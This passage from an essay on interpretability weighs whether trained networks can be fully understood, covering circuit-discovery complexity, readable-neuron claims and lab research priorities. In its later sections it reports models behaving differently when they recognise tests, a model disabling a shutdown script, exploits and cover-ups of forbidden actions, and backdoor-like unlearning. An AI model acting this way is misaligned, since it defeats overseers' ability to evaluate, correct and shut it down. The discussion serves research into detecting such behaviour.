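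They conclude that we can understand a network's architecture, learning rule and objective, but perhaps not what training produces. They expect the same of brains, and suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. They present this as a conjecture, and note that many things that seemed impossible turned out to be possible.

Physicists can predict what a gas will do from its temperature and pressure, without knowing the position and speed of every molecule. Many neuroscientists hope for a similar intermediate description of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording object that atoms in a gas are identical and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. They accept rough models of simple tasks, such as the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves, but argue that no compact model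 can work well in an environment that can't itself be described compactly.

### Short rules that nobody can use

The number of possible games is weak evidence that Go has no short strategy. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With large heaps the number of games is astronomical, yet a player can play perfectly by writing the heap sizes in binary and moving so that every column has an even number of 1s. With heaps of 3, 5 and 7 (011, 101 and 111), only the last column is odd, so taking one counter from any heap is a winning move. The argument that Go has no short strategy therefore depends on people's failure to find one.

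Go has a short rule for perfect play, which is to avoid any move that lets the opponent force a win. The same rule works for tic-tac-toe, where a patient player can check every continuation, but Go has far too many continuations to check.

A trained Go network can have a short description too. AlphaZero, a later program, learned Go and chess by playing against itself, without facts about the outside world. Its weights are determined by the training code, the rules of the game and the random numbers used in training, so anyone with enough computing power could in principle regenerate the network from a few pages. Those pages would be useless for working out why the network prefers one move to another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but usually no easier to understand.

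The first premise therefore needs to require that the description be not only short but also usable by a person without redoing most of the computation. Go is still a good example, because nobody has a description that meets both conditions.

People can still learn part of what such a network has learned. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, in which chess grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts by solving puzzles. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas behind the moves, though it is hard to judge how complete that understanding was. The grandmasters learned something about chess, which is easier than learning how AlphaZero computes its moves.

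### Separating a procedure from its facts

A different weakness of the balloon argument is that incompressible knowledge does not imply an incompressible mechanism. A shop till may store 20,000 prices that follow from no principle, but it works in a simple way, by looking up each item's price and adding it to the total. Someone who knows this can predict the effect of one wrong price without knowing the others.

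This explanation of the till would fail Lillicrap and Kording's test, because nobody could build an equally good till without the price list. The test is reasonable for a description meant to replace the system, but too strict for one meant to explain how it works. Lillicrap and Kording suggest dividing a description into compact principles and incompressible data, but their principles are those of learning and their data are what the system learns from. The till example suggests a similar division within the finished system.

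In language models, a procedure can sometimes be separated from the facts it uses. The swap that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin" seems to have changed only the fact and left the procedure alone. But in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so they consider facts distributed but still readable.

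Stored facts can't be separated from the procedure that uses them when the facts themselves do the computing. A network might recognise a balloon from thousands of weak cues, each weighted according to the others. Describing a thousand independent cues would take a thousand entries. If every pair can interact, the description must also cover 499,500 interactions, and there is no simple procedure separate from them. Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism about compact descriptions is more convincing for this kind of recognition than for questions about state capitals.

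Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. A network can handle new inputs only by exploiting regularities in its training data, and compression depends on such regularities. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms behind this ability. They don't extend it to answers that a network has merely memorised, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. It might be false, as Go illustrates, because a regularity can be real and useful to a network but too intricate for a person to follow.

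### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Even if a network contains a small circuit that people could understand, they still have to find it. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard this is in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). One of their problems, put as a yes-or-no question, is:

Given a network M, an input x and a number k, is there a set of at most k units that gives the same output as M on x without the rest of the network?

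They proved that this problem is NP-complete for networks made only of MLP layers. A proposed set is easy to check by running it. But in the worst cases, the work required by every known method for solving NP-complete problems grows explosively with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe no method can avoid this. In a network with 302 units, as many as the worm has neurons, trying every set of units would mean testing 2³⁰², or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, sets.

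A toy network shows how a sensible search can go wrong. Five units, A to E, feed six detectors, and all five units are on for some input. A detector turns on if at least one of its inputs is on, and the output turns on only if all six detectors are on.

| Unit | Detectors it feeds |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 4 |
| D | 2, 5 |
| E | 3, 6 |

Every detector has two inputs, so ablating any one of the five units changes nothing. If a researcher removes A and then B, the output stays on. C, D and E are now all essential, so the search stops at three units. Removing C, D and E instead would have left only A and B. Choosing the fewest units that cover all the detectors is a version of set cover, an NP-complete problem.

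In this example, it is easy to find a circuit from which no single unit can be removed without breaking it, but hard to find the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues likewise proved that some more modest questions about circuits are tractable. Many of the hard questions stay hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

Venkatakrishnan Ramaswamy had earlier reached a similar result for brains in *An algorithmic barrier to neural circuit understanding* (2019), though he counted experiments instead of computational steps. He proved that for the most extensive kinds of causal understanding, the number of experiments in which researchers disturb neurons must in many cases grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The proof assumes that P does not equal NP, which means some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. Lillicrap and Kording cite his work among the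 doubts about whether understanding trained networks is feasible.

Both results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works on every network (if P ≠ NP), but they don't show that the networks people train are among the hard ones. Training is also hard in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a three-unit network is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights. They only need good weights for real data, so they can do without a method guaranteed to succeed on any data.

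The results don't rule out small circuits either, so they don't strengthen the balloon argument. They do imply that, in practice, researchers who find a working circuit usually can't be sure it is the smallest. A separate problem is that several circuits may pass the same tests.

### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers have greatly overestimated how tangled trained networks are. He had helped establish the opposite view, that superposition makes single neurons unreadable without a tool such as a sparse autoencoder. He now thinks researchers can study the neurons directly.

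Part of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons became famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape that both share. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature feeds several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to retrieve, but he now reports that no later neuron uses that combination.

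He also retrained the network with architectural improvements developed since the original, keeping its size and training data the same. This raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99–100%. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the smaller ones represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated concepts. These experiments are good evidence that a shortage of neurons need not produce arbitrary mixtures. They do not make the original network easy to interpret, since its architecture still produces messy late layers when he retrains it.

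Cammarata's evidence for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

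Cammarata acknowledges that the new figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He sees this as one job that expanded to related cases. The history explains the combination, but someone who knew only the label "iy" would not have predicted the neuron's response to "do it yourself".

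He extends the claim to most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, and promises details in a companion paper. That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called "experts".

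Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron they studied. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In a stricter test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the neurons contribute, although Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

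Cammarata and his coauthors work at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability technology and would benefit if people believed large models are readable. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Anthropic backs the company and that OpenAI considered buying it. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks. Goodfire's commercial interest makes tests by outsiders more valuable, though it does not count against the measurements.

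### Criticism and outside tests

Newsroom America also reports several researchers' objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic picture, and estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of modular addition, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far, and says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

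Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons whose main job someone can name, and Hilton's 0.01% is an estimate of how much of the whole computation anyone understands, so the two figures need not contradict each other. Every transistor in the video-game chip has a known job as a switch, but someone who knew only that would understand almost nothing about how the chip runs Donkey Kong.

Other work supports parts of Cammarata's view. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, not only at what makes it fire, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the author of a Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but it promotes the word "John" for both. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer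 MLP neurons* that overlapping features would cause too much interference if they occurred everywhere. She expects them mainly in the running total to which each layer adds its output, where the need for compression is much greater.

A test by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), reported in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, is less encouraging about compactness. The group points out that all the companion paper's figures on how few neurons matter come from one model. It tested 23 models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep on every token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (non-mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of their total.

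| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

They also suspect that mixture-of-experts models make neurons look more specialised than they are, because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

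At 15 words per neuron, describing the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for one token would take about 4.3 million words, and that would not cover how the neurons interact. Explaining a particular answer may require far fewer neurons, and inneratom-ai credit the research group Transluce with showing that neuron circuits can be both sparse and faithful. But readable neurons do not by themselves give the compact description that Lillicrap and Kording asked for. They would make it easier to look up any part of a very long description, which would still be a big improvement on one that nobody can read.

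### Explaining how training produces the network

Lillicrap and Kording propose explaining how a network learns to perform its task instead. Someone who knows the architecture, objective and learning rule can train a network for a new task, whereas a trained network's weights alone are of little use beyond the task it already performs.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and their colleagues argue that a theory of this process is emerging. They call it *learning mechanics*. Its starting point is the rule that changes the weights θ at each step of training:

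θ(next) = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss, ∇L measures how the loss changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Researchers can record every weight at every step, but the process is still hard to describe because a huge number of weights influence one another as they change.

One reason for optimism is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including *linear* networks, which have no N function between their layers. The smallest interesting example has just two weights. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct answer is the input times a. If the loss is ½(a − w₁w₂)², the weights start out equal and the steps are very small, then the product s = w₁w₂ changes at the rate

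ds/dt = 2s(a − s)

Learning is slow while s is small because each weight's effect depends on the size of the other. The network therefore seems to learn almost nothing at first and then improves quickly. Starting from s = 0.001, it takes about 3.5 units of time to get halfway to a = 1, but only 1.9 to get halfway to a = 2. In larger linear networks, each pattern in the data can follow its own copy of this equation, with a as the pattern's strength, so the network learns strong patterns before weak ones.

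For realistic networks, Simon and colleagues look for laws about broad quantities, such as how performance improves with size and data. They compare this approach to physics, including the physics of gases. Lillicrap and Kording's objection to the gas analogy is weaker here. Before training, the units in a layer are interchangeable because their weights are drawn from the same random distribution. Training makes them different, but a theory that predicts only averages doesn't need to include what each unit has learned.

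The theory is far from complete. Simon and colleagues write that engineers still train networks with methods discovered largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work. This approach also has a problem with data, because what a network learns depends on its data, and nobody has a simple description of the data that language models learn from.

Simon and colleagues do not expect learning mechanics to describe everything. They hope it will be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology, each supporting the other. A law about average performance won't explain why Haiku answered "Austin", for example. For modular addition, researchers eventually explained how training gives each neuron a single frequency, but others had already found the frequencies by examining a trained network.

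## Is a complete account worth seeking?

Even if a large network has a complete mechanistic account that people could use, finding it may take more work than it is worth. Many interpretability researchers started out hoping to reverse-engineer networks completely, as Neel Nanda and colleagues tried to do with the network that adds. Nanda now leads a team at Google DeepMind that has given up this aim for large models, and Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. Other researchers think the aim is still worth pursuing.

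### Google DeepMind's change of course

The Google DeepMind team explained its decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025. It now chooses problems whose solutions would help make much more capable AI safe, and measures progress with *proxy tasks*, objective tests that researchers can run on today's models. In one such task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it.

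The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised a test, it chose the most ethical option. Anthropic researchers under Jack Lindsey then made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes the vector as the difference between the activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking to a real user".

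When the researchers subtracted this vector from the model's activations during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They didn't know how the model recognised tests or how recognising them changed its choices. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent far more effort, did no better than the single pair of prompts.

The 8% may not be the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The vector could contain something besides the recognition of tests, such as a concept related to misbehaving, in which case subtracting it might cause the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts that it happened. Lindsey's team also found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead to any blackmail, so the model's silence about tests was not enough to show that a vector had removed its recognition of them. Researchers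 could check for other effects by applying the vector where the model already treats the user as real, since a vector that only removes the recognition of tests should change little there.

The team changed course partly because models had improved. Before 2025, researchers had discussed models that behave differently when tested, but had seen only minor examples. The team was also disappointed with attempts to reverse-engineer networks completely. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away, and larger ones find new concepts in what smaller ones left unexplained. Modern models also choose words partly at random, use outside tools and work over many turns, so an account of how a model produces one word covers very little of what it does.

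The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and it thinks it learned little in the first six months because it was mostly trying to reduce their error. Nobody could say how small the error had to be for the method to be useful. The team learned more by trying the method on tasks. For example, it had expected probes built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are useful for finding hypotheses nobody had thought of, but work less well than simple probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want.

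Sometimes the team doesn't look inside the model. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers told it the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

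For testing and monitoring current models, a method only has to work, and simple methods often do. But a method might pass its proxy task and still fail at the problem the task stands for. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", and misses strategic deception. If methods that succeeded on today's proxy tasks kept failing on the next generation of models, that would be strong evidence against the pragmatic approach.

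### Molecules and weather forecasts

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had gone further in May 2025 in their AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They recommend putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it will fail. They regard large networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the whole has properties that a few parts would not have. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

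Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that a huge model has a description short enough for a person to keep in mind. They add that a summary that short would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks arise.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor track record. In a 2020 study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one dataset and to different kinds in another. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did a single task. They found a group of parts that seemed to be involved, but these parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

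Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. They note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that single parts reveal little. But the remaining layers may be compensating, as other parts of a monkey's brain seem to do when researchers silence LIP.

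Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about unusual cases also counts against their own proposal. A single direction averaged over many examples is an even shorter summary than a circuit, and steering vectors already fail on some inputs. Mechanistic work, meanwhile, has found a few unusual cases. Gurnee and colleagues used their account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to find sequences that disrupt the count. Five months before that account appeared, Hendrycks and Hiscott had described the returns from interpretability as roughly nonexistent, and that description is no longer fair.

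The comparison with weather shows that an explanation can ignore molecules. But traditional weather forecasts use equations for how air, heat and moisture move, which describe a mechanism at a coarser level. The account of the fly's compass similarly deals with groups of neurons and ignores most of what happens inside each cell. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore have a good case for choosing a higher level, but a weaker one for giving up on mechanisms.

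Google DeepMind describes a project that found a useful higher-level description of *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through problems in writing. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared one with the *base model* it was made from. The two models' predictions for the next word differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. After "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well. The researchers guessed that the base model could already reconsider but didn't do so at the right times. They let it write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to steer it into reconsidering. They had not traced any circuits, but this hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, as one would expect if their guess was right.

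### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on sparse transformers, published a personal reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a few days after Google DeepMind's announcement. He gives two reasons for trying to understand networks fully.

One reason to seek a complete account is that behaviour can fit several explanations equally well. For example, a model that is scheming may behave just like one that is not. Gao compares this to looking for a fault in software. Programmers who print a few values as a program runs learn a little each time, but they can build up a misleading picture. With a debugger, they can examine the program's internal state directly and may discover at once that several of their assumptions were wrong.

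Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably look very different from current models. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to know which changes would make it fail. Without that kind of knowledge, someone who fixes a program by changing settings at random has no idea when it will next break. Gao's standard is therefore meant to help people make repairs and predict behaviour in new conditions.

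Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the first reason, since its 0% result could have come from a well-behaved model or from one that recognised tests. But a simple activation difference was enough to cast doubt on good behaviour as the explanation, so the example supports looking inside models more than understanding them completely. The remaining doubt about the 8% is a better argument for Gao's position, because settling it requires knowing what else the vector changes.

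Critics of the ambitious programme say it lacks a way to measure progress. Gao replies that researchers can test whether people's explanations of features are good enough to replace the real activations, and whether a proposed circuit passes *causal scrubbing*. In causal scrubbing, researchers take the activity that should not matter if the explanation is right, replace it with activity from other inputs, and check that the model still performs well. Every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests the field has devised, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao takes the zero scores as a sign that the strictest tests will remain useful for a long time, but the scores also show how far current methods are from full understanding.

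Gao has made progress. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 handles sentences like the one about Mary and John with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the new circuits are simpler partly because the team trained simpler networks, with few connections. Gao acknowledges this, and that neurons picked at random from these networks are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. He hopes to eventually build a fully readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which might teach researchers how to build a readable GPT-2.

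A commenter on the essay objects that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Gao might reply that people only need to be able to answer particular questions, given enough time. The commenter answers that being certain about even one question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model would change the answer. Even for the small pizza network, the best short proof gave only a loose guarantee. If researchers settle for answers that are just more reliable than those from other methods, the commenter sees little reason to call the programme ambitious. The commenter still wants most of this research to continue, partly because it may apply to very different future systems.

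Another commenter thinks pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less than a fuller account could. When developers use a warning signal to correct a model, they also encourage forms of the unwanted behaviour that don't trigger it. A fuller account might let them correct the cause instead. This is a good reason to want such an account, but it doesn't show that researchers can produce one in time.

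Cammarata is more optimistic about how long a complete account would take, because he expects researchers to use large numbers of AI agents to run experiments on neurons. He calls his retrained image network the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands. De Regt would distinguish this feeling from understanding. A better test would be whether Cammarata can predict the network's mistakes.

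Gao's programme would look much worse if full accounts of small networks kept failing to help with larger ones, or if they predicted new behaviour no better than ordinary testing does. We can't check the first condition yet, because nobody has a full account of a language model of any useful size.

### Curiosity and measurable results

Some researchers worry that demanding measurable results will displace the research that leads to understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that interpretability methods have to compete with methods that never look inside a model and require fewer resources. The work that wins this competition then survives, even if other work would have explained more. A commenter on the Google DeepMind article adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for.

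Google DeepMind concedes that the greatest insights may come from undirected research, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team usually allows about two weeks of free exploration before checking for something testable. It also counts a correct prediction about an intervention as a result, even if the prediction has no obvious connection to safety. This protects research that has already produced a hypothesis, but research that needs several years to produce one would still struggle. The modular addition studies suggest that important corrections can take that long.

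Lindsey's team generally uses objective tasks to check a finding at the end rather than to guide the search. According to Google DeepMind, the team's Sonnet 4.5 result began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating a test as real use. Google DeepMind thinks this approach works unusually well for them because they have good judgement and are often the first to examine a new model.

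### Anthropic's priorities in 2026

For a long time, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand networks fully, by dividing them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact to produce behaviour, as in its attribution graphs. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at several levels of abstraction.

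One reason is that developers may soon learn less by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Google DeepMind's investigation of the shutdown script depended on written reasoning and might have been much harder with models like these. Monitoring will increasingly have to use activations instead of written reasoning.

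Another reason is that models have already done serious things that need explaining. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits by Claude and other models against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what information was active in the model when it acted and what in the situation influenced its decision. The team also wants to predict how its training will affect the alignment of future models.

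These reasons show that Anthropic has urgent uses for partial accounts, but they don't imply that a complete account is impossible. An investigator can explain one incident without explaining the whole model, just as an engineer can trace a crash to a worn brake without a theory of the whole car. The new priorities would be a mistake if such investigations kept failing because the partial methods couldn't detect the relevant mechanism.

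*Natural language autoencoders* show what a higher-level description might look like. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to turn an activation h into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards them for making

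|h − ĥ|²

as small as possible, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was in a test although its text did not mention one. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. On a benchmark that involves investigating a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with access to the descriptions outperformed the baselines.

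The training objective does not require the descriptions to be true. If the second copy learned to read "the user is a doctor" as something else, it could still rebuild the activation. The descriptions become more informative during training, but *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that they can describe thoughts that the model never had, and that readers can't trace a statement back to a part of the activation. The method therefore tracks what a model represents, provided its descriptions are checked against other evidence, but doesn't explain how the model uses what it represents.

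### Predicting the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about artificial networks that predict the activity of real neurons. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network trained to recognise objects. They recorded from 107 sites in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, while three monkeys looked at several hundred natural images. For each site, they fitted a mapping from the network's activations to the site's firing rate. On natural images, the mappings predicted about 89% of the variation that was not noise.

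They then used the network to design new images. To make site i fire as fast as possible, they repeatedly adjusted the pixels of an image in the direction that raised the predicted firing rate rᵢ:

image(next) = image + η ∂rᵢ/∂image

Training a network works in much the same way, except that it changes the weights, while this method changes only the picture. When the monkeys saw the finished images, a typical site fired about 39% faster than it had for the best natural image. The researchers also designed images to activate one site while keeping others quiet, which worked for many of the targeted sites, though the control was incomplete. Predictions were less accurate for the synthetic images and captured only about half of the variation.

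The experiment shows considerable control over neurons in V4, although the researchers did not test whether this control changed the monkeys' behaviour. Nobody could explain what the network's individual parts contributed, and the fitted mappings don't correspond to any known wiring. Bashivan and colleagues write of the knowledge "embedded" in the network, which is reasonable if knowledge means the ability to predict and control, but the network does not explain how V4 produces its responses.

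A newer model is a *digital twin* of the mouse visual cortex, a simulation that imitates the responses of particular recorded neurons. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Eric Wang, Paul Fahey and colleagues trained its shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching videos, and could then adapt it to a new mouse with much less data. The twin was trained only on natural videos, but it also predicted responses to artificial patterns such as noise and coherent motion, which is a much harder test than predicting responses to more natural videos.

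Researchers can show a twin millions of images, far more than a mouse could watch. One team used a twin to measure what each of many neurons responds to, then compared the results with a map of the neurons' connections. Neurons that responded to similar features were more likely to be connected. Whether they responded to the same part of the visual field mattered less. The twin helped produce this finding about wiring even though its own parts do not correspond to cells. Predicting what would happen if a particular type of cell died would still require experiments or a different model. If twins turned out to predict the effects of such damage accurately, the case for a separate mechanistic account would be weaker.

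The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2021) that scientists often have to trade some understanding for more accurate predictions, or the reverse. Her examples are models of the visual system and the motor cortex. Artificial networks can predict more accurately than simpler models, but scientists can more easily see how a simpler model works and reason with it. Accuracy matters more when a network decodes a patient's intended movements from neural activity to control a robotic arm.

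Chirimuuta thinks a simple model can provide understanding even if it is partly false. This fits de Regt's emphasis on what scientists can do with a theory, but conflicts with Thompson's view that the truth of an explanation comes first. The trade-off between simplicity and accuracy also has exceptions, such as the account of the fly's compass, which is simple and still predicts what happens when the fly turns. Chirimuuta's argument would be weaker if researchers could often make accurate models of the cortex simple enough to follow, without losing accuracy.

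### Repair and unfamiliar inputs

Repair doesn't always require knowing the full mechanism, although incomplete understanding might be especially risky for this task. Google DeepMind describes a project in which Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang trained a model on data where every example contained a misleading cue. They had to keep the model from learning the cue without changing the data. They eventually succeeded by ablating the directions for unwanted concepts during training, which required identifying those concepts but not the circuits that use them.

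*Unlearning* is a more worrying case. Developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge and usually judge success by its lower scores on a test. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the facts instead of removing them. Some appear to work like a *backdoor*, in which a particular trigger switches a model into different behaviour. A developer who looked only at the scores would think the unlearning had succeeded. Shone and Dunlap found evidence to the contrary in the neurons, which supports Gao's claim that looking inside a model can separate explanations that its behaviour cannot.

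In the same study, Shone and Dunlap got mixed results when they used readable parts for other purposes. Single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that only wants to filter harmful text therefore has little reason to prefer the more interpretable method.

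Forecasting what a model will do in unfamiliar conditions would be a more direct test of the ambitious programme. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), proposes asking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The test would use random strings of words, malicious prompts and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. Cammarata and his colleagues have reported how well their descriptions predict when neurons fire, but testingthewaters asks whether the descriptions predict this as well on these kinds of text.

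Running a model on a given prompt always predicts its answer at least as well as an explanation can. An explanation is more useful when there are too many possible prompts to try, or when trying them would be dangerous. Developers would then want to use it to predict which untested inputs will cause trouble, as Gurnee and colleagues did for line breaks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that models designed to be readable might combine practical benefits with the older goal of full understanding, but says it is unclear whether they can achieve that goal. For now they are also too expensive to replace the largest models, so forecasts about those models will have to rely on partial accounts and extensive testing.
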